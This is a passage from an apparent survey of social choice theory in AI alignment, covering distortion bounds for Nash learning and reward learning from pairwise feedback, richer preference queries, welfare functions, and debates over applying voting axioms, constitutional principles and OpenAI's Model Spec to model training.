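The proof uses a population in which every pair of responses splits evenly. At η = 5, let 20% of annotators value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, and let the other 80% value a at 0 and everything else at 0.101. The minority almost always chooses a, while the majority chooses against it only 62% of the time, so a wins exactly half its comparisons. The other responses also tie with one another. Nothing in the data distinguishes a, so a method can only guess which response is best. But a has an average utility of 0.2, while each other response has 0.081, so with many responses, guessing falls short of a's average utility by a factor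 of about 2.5. A larger majority with weaker preferences raises this factor to 2.53.

Asking each annotator more questions could reveal the minority, but Gölz and colleagues show that a common axiom limits how much this can help. The axiom concerns Condorcet losers, which are responses that lose to every other response by majority. It requires a rule to give a Condorcet loser a probability of at most 1/m, where m is the number of responses. A slight change to the numbers turns response a into a Condorcet loser while it still has the highest average utility. Any rule that satisfies the axiom therefore has a distortion of at least D(η), however many comparisons each annotator makes. This is a reason to drop the axiom for anyone who treats axioms only as a means to welfare.

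### Why Nash learning reaches the limit

Nash learning achieves a distortion of exactly D(η), so no method has a better guarantee from one comparison per annotator. The proof replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. For utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma(\eta(u-v)) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\,(L\,u - \ell\,v), \qquad L = \tfrac14, \quad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\eta)-\frac12}{\eta}$$

Here L is the slope of the logistic function at zero, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and η. If u is at least v, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, which gives ηL(u − v), and replacing the L that multiplies v with the smaller ℓ can only increase this. If u is below v, comparing the curve with its chord gives the same bound.

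The Nash policy π at least breaks even against every other policy, including the policy π* with the highest welfare. Averaging the inequality over annotators and over responses from the two policies gives

$$0 \le \eta\,\big(L\,W(\pi) - \ell\,W(\pi^*)\big)$$

so W(π*)/W(π) is at most L/ℓ, which equals D(η). At η = 5, L is 0.25 and ℓ is 0.0987, and their ratio is 2.53.

For standard reward learning without a KL penalty, which always outputs the Borda winner, Gölz and colleagues have to apply the inequality twice, so their upper bound is D(η)², or 6.4 at η = 5. They also prove that the distortion is at least about η when η is large, roughly twice that of Nash learning. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) prove an upper bound of 2D(η) when every pair counts equally. This is 5.1 at η = 5, and it is tighter than D(η)² when η is above about 3.8. They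 prove the same bound for Copeland, so keeping only the majority preference in each pair doesn't worsen this guarantee.

Random dictatorship does much worse, because its distortion grows with the number of responses. Suppose everyone values one response at 0.01 and 99 others at 0. At η = 5, only 1.05% of annotators report the good response as their favourite, so the rule achieves about 1/95 of the possible welfare. Borda would select the good response, given enough data. The example also shows a weakness of distortion as a measure, since the rule scores very badly even though nobody loses more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

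Alipour and Goyal see their results as reconciling welfare with the axioms. In older models of distortion, where people rank without noise, counting first places is among the best deterministic rules, while Borda and Copeland have unbounded distortion. Adding noise reverses this, and the distortion of counting first places can then grow exponentially with η until the number of responses limits it.

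### What a KL penalty changes

With a KL penalty, the fair comparison is with the best policy that stays at least as close to the starting model as the trained policy does. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning keeps its guarantee of D(η) for any starting model and any penalty strength. The same proof works because the Nash policy is still preferred at least half the time, on average, over every policy that close to the starting model.

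Reward learning loses its guarantee, and its distortion can grow exponentially with η. The following case uses their construction with η = 5:

| Response | Value to 97% | Value to 3% | Average | Share preferring it to c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.030 | 3.6% |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.970 | – |

Suppose c makes up 99% of the responses in the comparison data. Then nearly every comparison that involves a or b is against c, and b does slightly better against c than a does. Reward learning therefore gives b a higher reward than a, although 71% of annotators prefer a to b.

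Without a KL penalty this would be harmless, because training would choose c. But suppose the starting model writes a and b half the time each, and writes c so rarely that training can't make it common within the KL limit. Training then shifts the model towards b, which has less than a sixth of the average value of a. Nash learning compares a with b directly and chooses a. In a similar case with η = 10 and a minority of 0.03%, average value falls by a factor of more than 300.

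Oko, Ulichney and colleagues prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this exponential loss comes from training data that look very different from what the starting model writes. They study reward learning with rewards clipped to fixed limits. When the comparison data come from the starting model, this method's distortion is within a constant factor of the optimum. With a mismatch, and for a representative range of penalty strengths, distortion grows roughly in proportion to η times the largest log-ratio of a response's probability in the data to its probability under the starting model.

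Developers can therefore avoid the worst losses by collecting comparisons of the starting model's own responses. Reusing an old dataset, or one made from another company's models, is riskier. The exponential bound is a good reason to check where the comparisons came from, but a weaker reason to abandon reward learning.

Average welfare can also be high when one group does badly. If half the users value only a and half value only b, no single policy gives an average above 0.5, but a model that knows each user's group could give everyone a utility of 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to users in different groups. The method uses one comparison per user and, with enough data, guarantees a distortion of D(η) or better within every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. The benchmark for each group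 is the best single policy for that group.

A test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training and held-out ratings to measure welfare. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Both figures are close to 1, which suggests that actual losses can be modest, though rating four coffees is very different from judging open-ended text.

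### What richer questions buy

Asking the same person twice can reveal how much people care. Suppose y and y' split the annotators evenly. If everyone is indifferent, a person who answers the question twice will give the same answer half the time. If half the annotators value y more by 1 and half value y' more by 1, then at η = 5 they will repeat their answers 98.7% of the time. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to estimate how much reward gaps vary across the population, and add a correction for this variation to DPO. The correction is approximate, and it assumes that the two answers have independent noise, so someone who repeats a remembered answer would appear to have a strong preference.

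Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that one comparison per annotator can be enough to maximise average welfare under stronger assumptions. They assume that utilities are linear in known features, that every annotator's weight vector has length 1, and that developers can choose comparisons in any direction of feature space.

The case of uniformly random directions shows why this works. We reverse the direction of each comparison if the annotator rejected the option it favours, then average the results. The parts at right angles to each annotator's weights cancel out, so the average points along the population's mean weight vector. Hollender and Kraiczy's guarantee for uniform comparisons relies on the same symmetry. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply because the weight vectors have a fixed length, so nobody can care more than others about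 everything. Someone who cares less about one kind of difference must care more about another, and we can learn which from their answers to varied questions.

With one comparison per annotator, we still can't tell how unequal the results are. Suppose half the annotators in one population have weights (1, 0) and half have (−1, 0), while in another population half have (0, 1) and half have (0, −1). Every question splits both populations evenly, leaving aside questions on which everyone is indifferent. But a response with features (1, 0) gives half of the first population a utility of 1 and the other half −1, and gives everyone in the second population 0.

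Asking each person two questions can distinguish the two populations. If the options differ by (1, 0.1) in one question and (1, −0.1) in the other, people in the first population always answer both the same way, and people in the second never do. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per annotator identify the whole distribution of weights. One comparison per annotator is enough if annotators also report whether their preference is strong.

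Another option is to ask annotators to pick the best of three responses. Suppose annotators split evenly on every pair among "dog", "cat" and "feline". If tastes for the three words are unrelated, annotators might pick each a third of the time. If the same people like both cat words, annotators will pick "dog" half the time and each cat word a quarter of the time. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise comparisons cannot identify such correlations in its model, while best-of-three choices can.

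Developers could also record how long each choice takes. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence accumulates as a random walk that drifts towards the option the person prefers. The person chooses when the walk reaches either option's threshold. A larger utility difference means a faster drift, so strong preferences produce quick choices. In the 60/40 example with η = 5, the people who barely care would take about two and a half times as long, on average, as those who care strongly.

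If the response time is ignored, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. If it is known, there is a weight w(T) for each time T such that

$$\mathbb{E}[Z\,w(T)] = v$$

where Z is +1 or −1 depending on the choice, and v is that person's utility difference. Averaging Z·w(T) over annotators therefore gives the average utility difference, even if each person makes only one anonymous choice.

The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so a cautious annotator who takes longer over every choice would seem to care less than a hasty one. Echenique and colleagues show how to estimate the threshold from the data. Long chatbot responses also take time to read. The model can allow for this, but the main results leave it out. In tests on simulated data and on people's choices between smaller, sooner and larger, later rewards, the method did about as well as one that was given the threshold. Standard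 preference datasets don't yet record response times, so nobody can run the same test on them.

### Welfare functions other than the average

An average doesn't reflect how welfare is shared. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2. Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, is higher for the equal response (4 versus 3 with two people). Egalitarian welfare, the utility of the worst-off person, is also higher (2 versus 1).

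However, these verdicts depend on where we set the zero of each person's utility scale. If we add 2 to all of the second person's utilities, the first response gives the two people 2 and 4, and the second gives them 3 and 3. Both rules now prefer the second response, although neither person's choices would change. The averages remain tied. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of rewards, plus a constant, gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons.

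| Welfare function | Ranks responses by | Information that suffices | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Average utility | One comparison per annotator | Linear utilities, weights of length 1, comparisons in any direction |
| Utilitarian | Average utility | One choice and its response time | Drift-diffusion model with a shared threshold |
| Risk-adjusted | Average utility minus a multiple of the standard deviation | Two comparisons per annotator, or one with its strength | As in the first row |
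| Nash | Average logarithm of utility, approximately | Two comparisons per annotator, or one with its strength | As in the first row, and all utilities positive |
| Egalitarian | Utility of the worst-off | Two comparisons per annotator, in principle | As in the first row |

The linear model sets the missing zero point by assuming that a response whose features are all zero has zero utility for everyone. An egalitarian rule is also hard to apply with limited data, because the worst-off people may be of a rare type that the sample barely includes. As a compromise for linear utilities, *Algorithmic Impact* proposes maximising total welfare subject to a limit on how much any person or group can lose. Protecting the worst-off person as far as possible is a special case of this rule.

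### Can welfare be compared between people?

A long-standing objection is that adding up people's utilities makes no sense, because nothing shows that one person's unit of satisfaction equals another's. Someone who chooses without mistakes would make the same choices if all their utilities were ten times as large.

A common reply is to normalise, for example by setting each person's favourite response to 1 and least favourite to 0. This gives everyone the same range of influence, but it treats a person who hardly cares about the responses like one who cares a great deal. It also makes the result depend on which responses are available. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer b to a, and the other 40% prefer a to b. After normalisation, b wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Now suppose we add a response c that the 60% find terrible, so that for them the gap between a and c is nine times the gap between b and a,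 while the 40% like c exactly as much as b. For the 60%, the normalised values become 1 for b, 0.9 for a and 0 for c. Response a now wins by 0.94 to 0.6, although nobody has changed their mind about a and b. This violates Arrow's independence condition, which scores on a common scale satisfy.

Echenique and colleagues accept that utilities must be comparable across people to some degree. They cite Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, who in 1977 traced Arrow's impossibility to the assumption that utilities are only rankings and cannot be compared. With enough comparability, a utilitarian rule becomes possible. Averaging requires utility differences to be comparable across people, while an egalitarian rule requires utility levels to be comparable. Nash welfare requires neither, because multiplying one person's utilities by a positive constant doesn't change how it ranks responses. It still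 requires a fixed zero for each person.

Because distortion is a ratio, it also depends on where zero is set. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt leaves all preferences unchanged but changes the absolute level of welfare. One example is the population at η = 5 where the best response averages 0.2 and the others 0.081. If we halve every utility, add 0.5 and double η, every choice probability stays the same. But the averages become 0.6 and 0.54, so the loss shrinks from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 1.1.

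Gölz and colleagues require only that utilities lie between 0 and 1, so people don't all have to use the full range. The upper bounds therefore also hold for populations normalised in the usual ways. But their model still compares people's utilities by using the same η for everyone. Under this model, more consistent choices imply stronger preferences, so an annotator who answers carelessly counts for less, however much the outcome matters to them.

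## Whether axioms from voting suit model training

Voting theorists wrote most of these axioms for elections, in which a fixed group of people choose from a short list of candidates. Developers of language models collect a few people's judgments of a tiny sample of possible responses, and use those judgments to shape answers for everyone. Researchers disagree about how well the axioms apply to model training.

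### The case for social choice

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers who train on conflicting feedback already use an aggregation rule, so they should choose it deliberately. One of their examples has 23 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | a ≻ b ≻ c |
| 4 | a ≻ c ≻ b |
| 9 | b ≻ c ≻ a |
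| 4 | c ≻ a ≻ b |
| 2 | c ≻ b ≻ a |

Three well-known rules pick three different winners from these votes. The Borda count selects c, with 25 points against 24 for b and 20 for a. Instant-runoff voting eliminates c, which has the fewest first places, and then selects a over b by 12 votes to 11. The pairwise majorities form a cycle, so the ranked pairs method discards the narrowest majority and selects b.

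Conitzer and colleagues expect that consulting a broader group in a principled way would make systems fairer, give more accurate feedback on factual questions and win wider acceptance, but they don't test whether it does. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks the responses to each prompt, an openly chosen rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. This is expensive because several people have to judge every prompt. Another proposal is to train a model that predicts people's ratings from their characteristics, and combine the predicted ratings of a simulated population. That works only if the predictions are good, and Eldagla and colleagues found that modelling personal tastes barely improved the predictions.

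### Rewriting the axioms for unseen responses and people

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, also want to use the theory but argue that its axioms need rewriting. In the standard model of an election, every voter ranks every candidate. In RLHF, each annotator sees only a few responses, the annotators may not resemble the users, and developers often pick the prompts by hand. A reward model also has to score any response to any prompt, including responses nobody has written yet, whereas an election produces a winner.

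Dai and Fleisig therefore define unanimity over the whole population and all possible responses. Let *a* and *a'* be the feature vectors of two prompt–response pairs, θᵢ the weights of person i, and f the learned reward. For a margin ε, the axiom requires

$$\langle \theta_i, a - a' \rangle > \varepsilon \ \text{ for every person } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(a) - f(a') > \varepsilon$$

The margin lets developers ignore trivial preferences, but they can't check this condition directly because no sample can establish that everyone in a population agrees.

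Their version of Condorcet consistency requires the same conclusion whenever the population average of ⟨θᵢ, a − a'⟩ exceeds ε. A minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with weak ones in this average, so it can conflict with the majority preference they say it captures. The new axiom is the average welfare standard. Scoring responses by the population's average weights always satisfies it, and any rule that satisfies it also satisfies their version of unanimity. When majorities form a cycle, no rule can satisfy an axiom that requires following the actual majority on every pair.

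Dai and Fleisig think some axioms no longer apply. For example, a rule against ties matters little when the output is a set of scores. They also consider strategyproofness less pressing when there are very many responses. But a large number of responses doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate under noisy RLHF, since that incentive exists even when each question has only two answers.

Halpern and colleagues emphasise that the reward model matters only through the policy it produces. Even if the reward ranks y above y', the trained model may generate y' more often because the starting model did.

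It therefore isn't obvious what unanimity should require of a policy when everyone prefers y to y'. Requiring the policy to produce y more often than y' seems too strict, since any particular wording of a long, excellent answer is less likely than a one-word reply. A weaker axiom would require training to raise the odds of y relative to y'. Exact KL-regularised training satisfies this whenever the reward ranks y above y'.

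### Questions with a right answer

If a user asks for the correct dose of a medicine, the answer needs to be true, and most annotators may be wrong. Condorcet's jury theorem also implies that when annotators judge independently and each is more likely to be wrong than right, a majority is even more likely to be wrong. If each annotator is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 annotators is right about 2% of the time.

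OpenAI makes a related distinction in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's published guidelines for model behavior. In fields with objective criteria, such as mathematics, a capable model can often work out what to do without detailed rules, but intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value against another.

The best reply is that social choice doesn't require equal votes. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that developers might drop anonymity and give more weight to experienced annotators. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time, lay annotators are right 60% of the time, everyone judges independently, and the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand. The expert's verdict multiplies the odds in favour of an answer by 9, and each lay verdict multiplies them by 1.5. The expert should therefore outweigh five lay annotators who disagree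 with the expert (1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6), but not six (1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4). To set such weights, developers need to estimate each annotator's accuracy, for example by using questions with known answers.

Even if axioms were useless for factual questions, they could still apply to many other disagreements. Errors in the responses contributed to only a minority of the disagreements that researchers examined in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Different non-factual questions may still need different rules. Dai and Fleisig cite the political theorist David Miller, who argued in 1992 that the Borda count often works well but that key normative decisions might call for majority rule.

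### Guarantees for every profile

An axiom has to hold on every profile, but a developer will encounter only some of them. An and Du argue that worst-case guarantees can be too pessimistic, because they rule out methods that would work well on realistic data. The guarantees can also be too optimistic, because a method proven to satisfy them may still fail badly when the data change or people start to act strategically.

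Dai and Fleisig point to smoothed analysis as a way to test how easily a failure disappears. It starts from a profile where a rule violates an axiom, changes the profile slightly at random, and calculates how likely the violation is to remain. Suppose 60% of people rank a ≻ b ≻ c and 40% rank b ≻ c ≻ a, and a tenth of the rankings are replaced with random ones. In a large population, a still beats each of the others with 59% of the vote, but b still wins the Borda count by 1.36 points to 1.18. Borda's failure to choose the Condorcet winner is therefore robust to this change. By contrast, a rule that fails only when two responses are exactly tied would almost never fail after such a change.

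Developers also have some control over which profiles they meet, because they choose the comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy used this to restore unanimity for linear rewards under idealised conditions. They leave open which comparisons should count when judging a method. Options include the pairs common in the data, the pairs that matter in the intended application, and all directions in feature space, weighted equally.

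An and Du would keep the axioms, but as specifications for designing a system and a checklist for auditing it. For example, a designer can build anonymity into a neural network, so that swapping two annotators' inputs cannot change the output. The designer could instead add a penalty for violations to the loss, but An and Du warn that such soft constraints may fail unnoticed. An audit would measure how often violations occur, as Nasipuri and colleagues did for linear rewards. For a developer, this rate is more informative than a proof that a violation is possible.

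### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a more basic objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence of what matters but should not be the target of training. Treating them as the target is common. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most leave values undefined and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

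The difference matters because answers depend on the question, so an aggregation rule could satisfy every axiom and still combine answers to the wrong question. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers show what they would enjoy, but not whether they think such a model would be right overall. Annotators who judge which of two responses is less harmful are applying a standard, and may not be expressing a wish of their own.

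If most annotators don't notice that a response demeans a minority, a model trained on their judgments will probably fail to detect it too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving priority to the people most directly affected by a harm, and they describe a possible veto for copyright holders. Either measure would violate anonymity, and a veto would also violate the majority axioms.

Their alternative is to align each AI system with standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, negotiated by the people affected. If people can't agree, developers could use standards that people would hypothetically accept, or let groups run separate systems when those systems have little effect on anyone else. *Alignment is social*, a 2025 conference talk, similarly describes human societies as aligning people through shared classifications of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour rather than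 by giving everyone the same preferences.

The strongest reply is that negotiated standards don't remove the need to combine judgments, because people also disagree about how to apply a standard. Conitzer and colleagues note that social choice theory covers judgments about propositions as well as preferences, and that these can produce contradictions of their own. Suppose a standard forbids a reply exactly when it identifies a private person and reveals information about that person's health. Three annotators judge a reply as follows:

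| Annotator | Identifies a private person? | Reveals health information? | Forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each annotator is consistent, but most find that the reply meets the first condition, most find that it meets the second, and yet most also find that it is not forbidden. Developers have to decide whether annotators should vote on the conditions or on the conclusion.

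Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a theory of negotiated standards will probably need social choice theory, along with game theory and bargaining theory. They distinguish the procedure that developers follow from the standard that makes an outcome right. On that view, an axiom is useful if rules that satisfy it tend to produce outcomes that meet the standard. Their objection therefore weakens the claim that axioms define good behaviour, but not the claim that axioms help in choosing a procedure.

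### Who votes, and on what

The axioms take the annotators and the responses as given, but developers choose both, and their choices can determine the result. In the 60/40 profile, the Borda count selects b. If the developers recruit 70% of their annotators from the first group and 30% from the second, the Borda count selects a, although it satisfies the same axioms in both cases.

Feedback also depends on which questions are asked and who answers them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey in which about 1,000 people ranked responses to prompts on sensitive subjects. OpenAI wrote or selected the prompts and generated the responses. The participants lived in 19 countries, but about a third were in the United States and all had to be able to read English. OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback and that its criteria for participants introduced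 selection bias.

Conitzer and colleagues propose starting with everyone the system will affect. Developers could draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives or delegate their votes. Others would have to speak for small children and animals. These methods help only once developers know who is affected, which is hard to determine for a chatbot with users around the world.

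Some axioms do limit what organisers and participants can do. False-name-proofness requires that nobody can gain by taking part under several accounts, which is a risk when developers collect feedback online. Robustness to near-duplicates reduces the influence of whoever writes the responses. But no axiom in this literature specifies which subjects developers should ask about, so the objection largely succeeds on this point.

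### Written principles as voters

The voters don't have to be people. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model reads a prompt, two responses and some written principles, and judges which response follows the principles better. The probabilities it gives to the two responses become training data. Conitzer and colleagues outline a version with explicit voting. People rank responses and justify their rankings by principles from a fixed menu. The system then learns to rate responses by each principle separately and to combine the ratings. The principles could come from an earlier vote among people.

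Unanimity is more likely among a few principles than among many people. If three principles each independently had an equal chance of favouring either of two responses, all three would agree on a quarter of pairs. If 1,000 people each independently had a 99% chance of preferring the same response, they would all agree on only about one pair in 23,000. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore consider the axiom more relevant to principles than to large groups of people.

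However, every principle can favor the worse response if the list omits something important. Suppose one response is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another but reveals someone's address. If no principle covers privacy, developers may have good reason to override the unanimous ranking. Human annotators can notice problems that the list doesn't cover.

Anonymity is much less plausible when the voters are principles rather than people. People are owed equal treatment, but there is no reason to give a principle about tone as much weight as one about preventing deaths. There is also no natural way to count principles. If someone writing the principles splits "be polite" into separate ones about courtesy, respect and tact, politeness gets three votes instead of one. Pairwise majority consistency would then let the three outvote a principle against helping poisoners. Developers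 would have to set the weights themselves, because the axioms don't specify them.

Arrow's theorem still applies, because three principles can produce a cycle among three responses just as three voters can. But the ban on dictators is much less compelling. Developers could put the principles in strict order of priority, so that each one only breaks ties left by those above it. This procedure satisfies unanimity and independence, and if the top principle never produces a tie, it is a dictator in Arrow's sense, but no person loses a say. The drawback is that the smallest gain on the top principle outweighs any loss on the others.

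Other axioms also apply differently when the voters are principles. Principles have no interests, so strategic misreporting can come only from the people who write or rank them. Proportional representation makes little sense here, because if two of six principles concern harmlessness, the model shouldn't follow them only a third of the time.

### How OpenAI says it handles conflicting feedback

OpenAI's Model Spec resolves conflicts between instructions by authority, not by votes. Each instruction has a level, and the model should follow the one with the higher level. A safety rule that users can't override takes precedence over a user's request for help making a bomb, but a request for a comic insult generally takes precedence over a default policy against abuse. This resembles a strict order of priority among principles, except that the levels depend partly on whether an instruction comes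 from OpenAI, a developer or a user.

People inside OpenAI decide what the Model Spec contains. Anyone at the company can propose changes, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. OpenAI reports that real consensus is often possible once people write down the trade-offs precisely.

In February 2025, OpenAI also wrote that it hoped to consider much broader public input in future and was already running pilot studies with around 1,000 people. In the survey it published that August, each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four responses to each. A language model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time on average. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often participants agreed with each other, since no single ranking can match everyone when people disagree.

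OpenAI then looked for changes that would reduce the remaining gaps. In one procedure, a language model proposed new wording, tested it, and selected the proposals that brought the Model Spec's rankings closer to the participants' rankings. If closeness means the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, this procedure is a rough search for Kemeny's ranking among the rankings that some wording of the document would produce. The results on linear rewards show that Kemeny's rule can violate unanimity when the available rankings are limited. OpenAI doesn't describe the procedure as a voting rule.

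Internal reviewers, rather than the procedure, made the final decisions. They considered the proposals alongside safety policy and practical constraints, then adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements, where the choice of aggregation rule matters most, for future research.

OpenAI doesn't mention any voting axiom in its account of the survey, and it justifies its order of authority by the need to balance users' freedom with safety. These documents cover only one company. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects keep only majority verdicts, but the projects usually do so to remove noise, not to satisfy an axiom. A Google Research employee co-wrote the survey, so interest in the axioms extends to at least one major developer, though this doesn't show that Google uses them in training.
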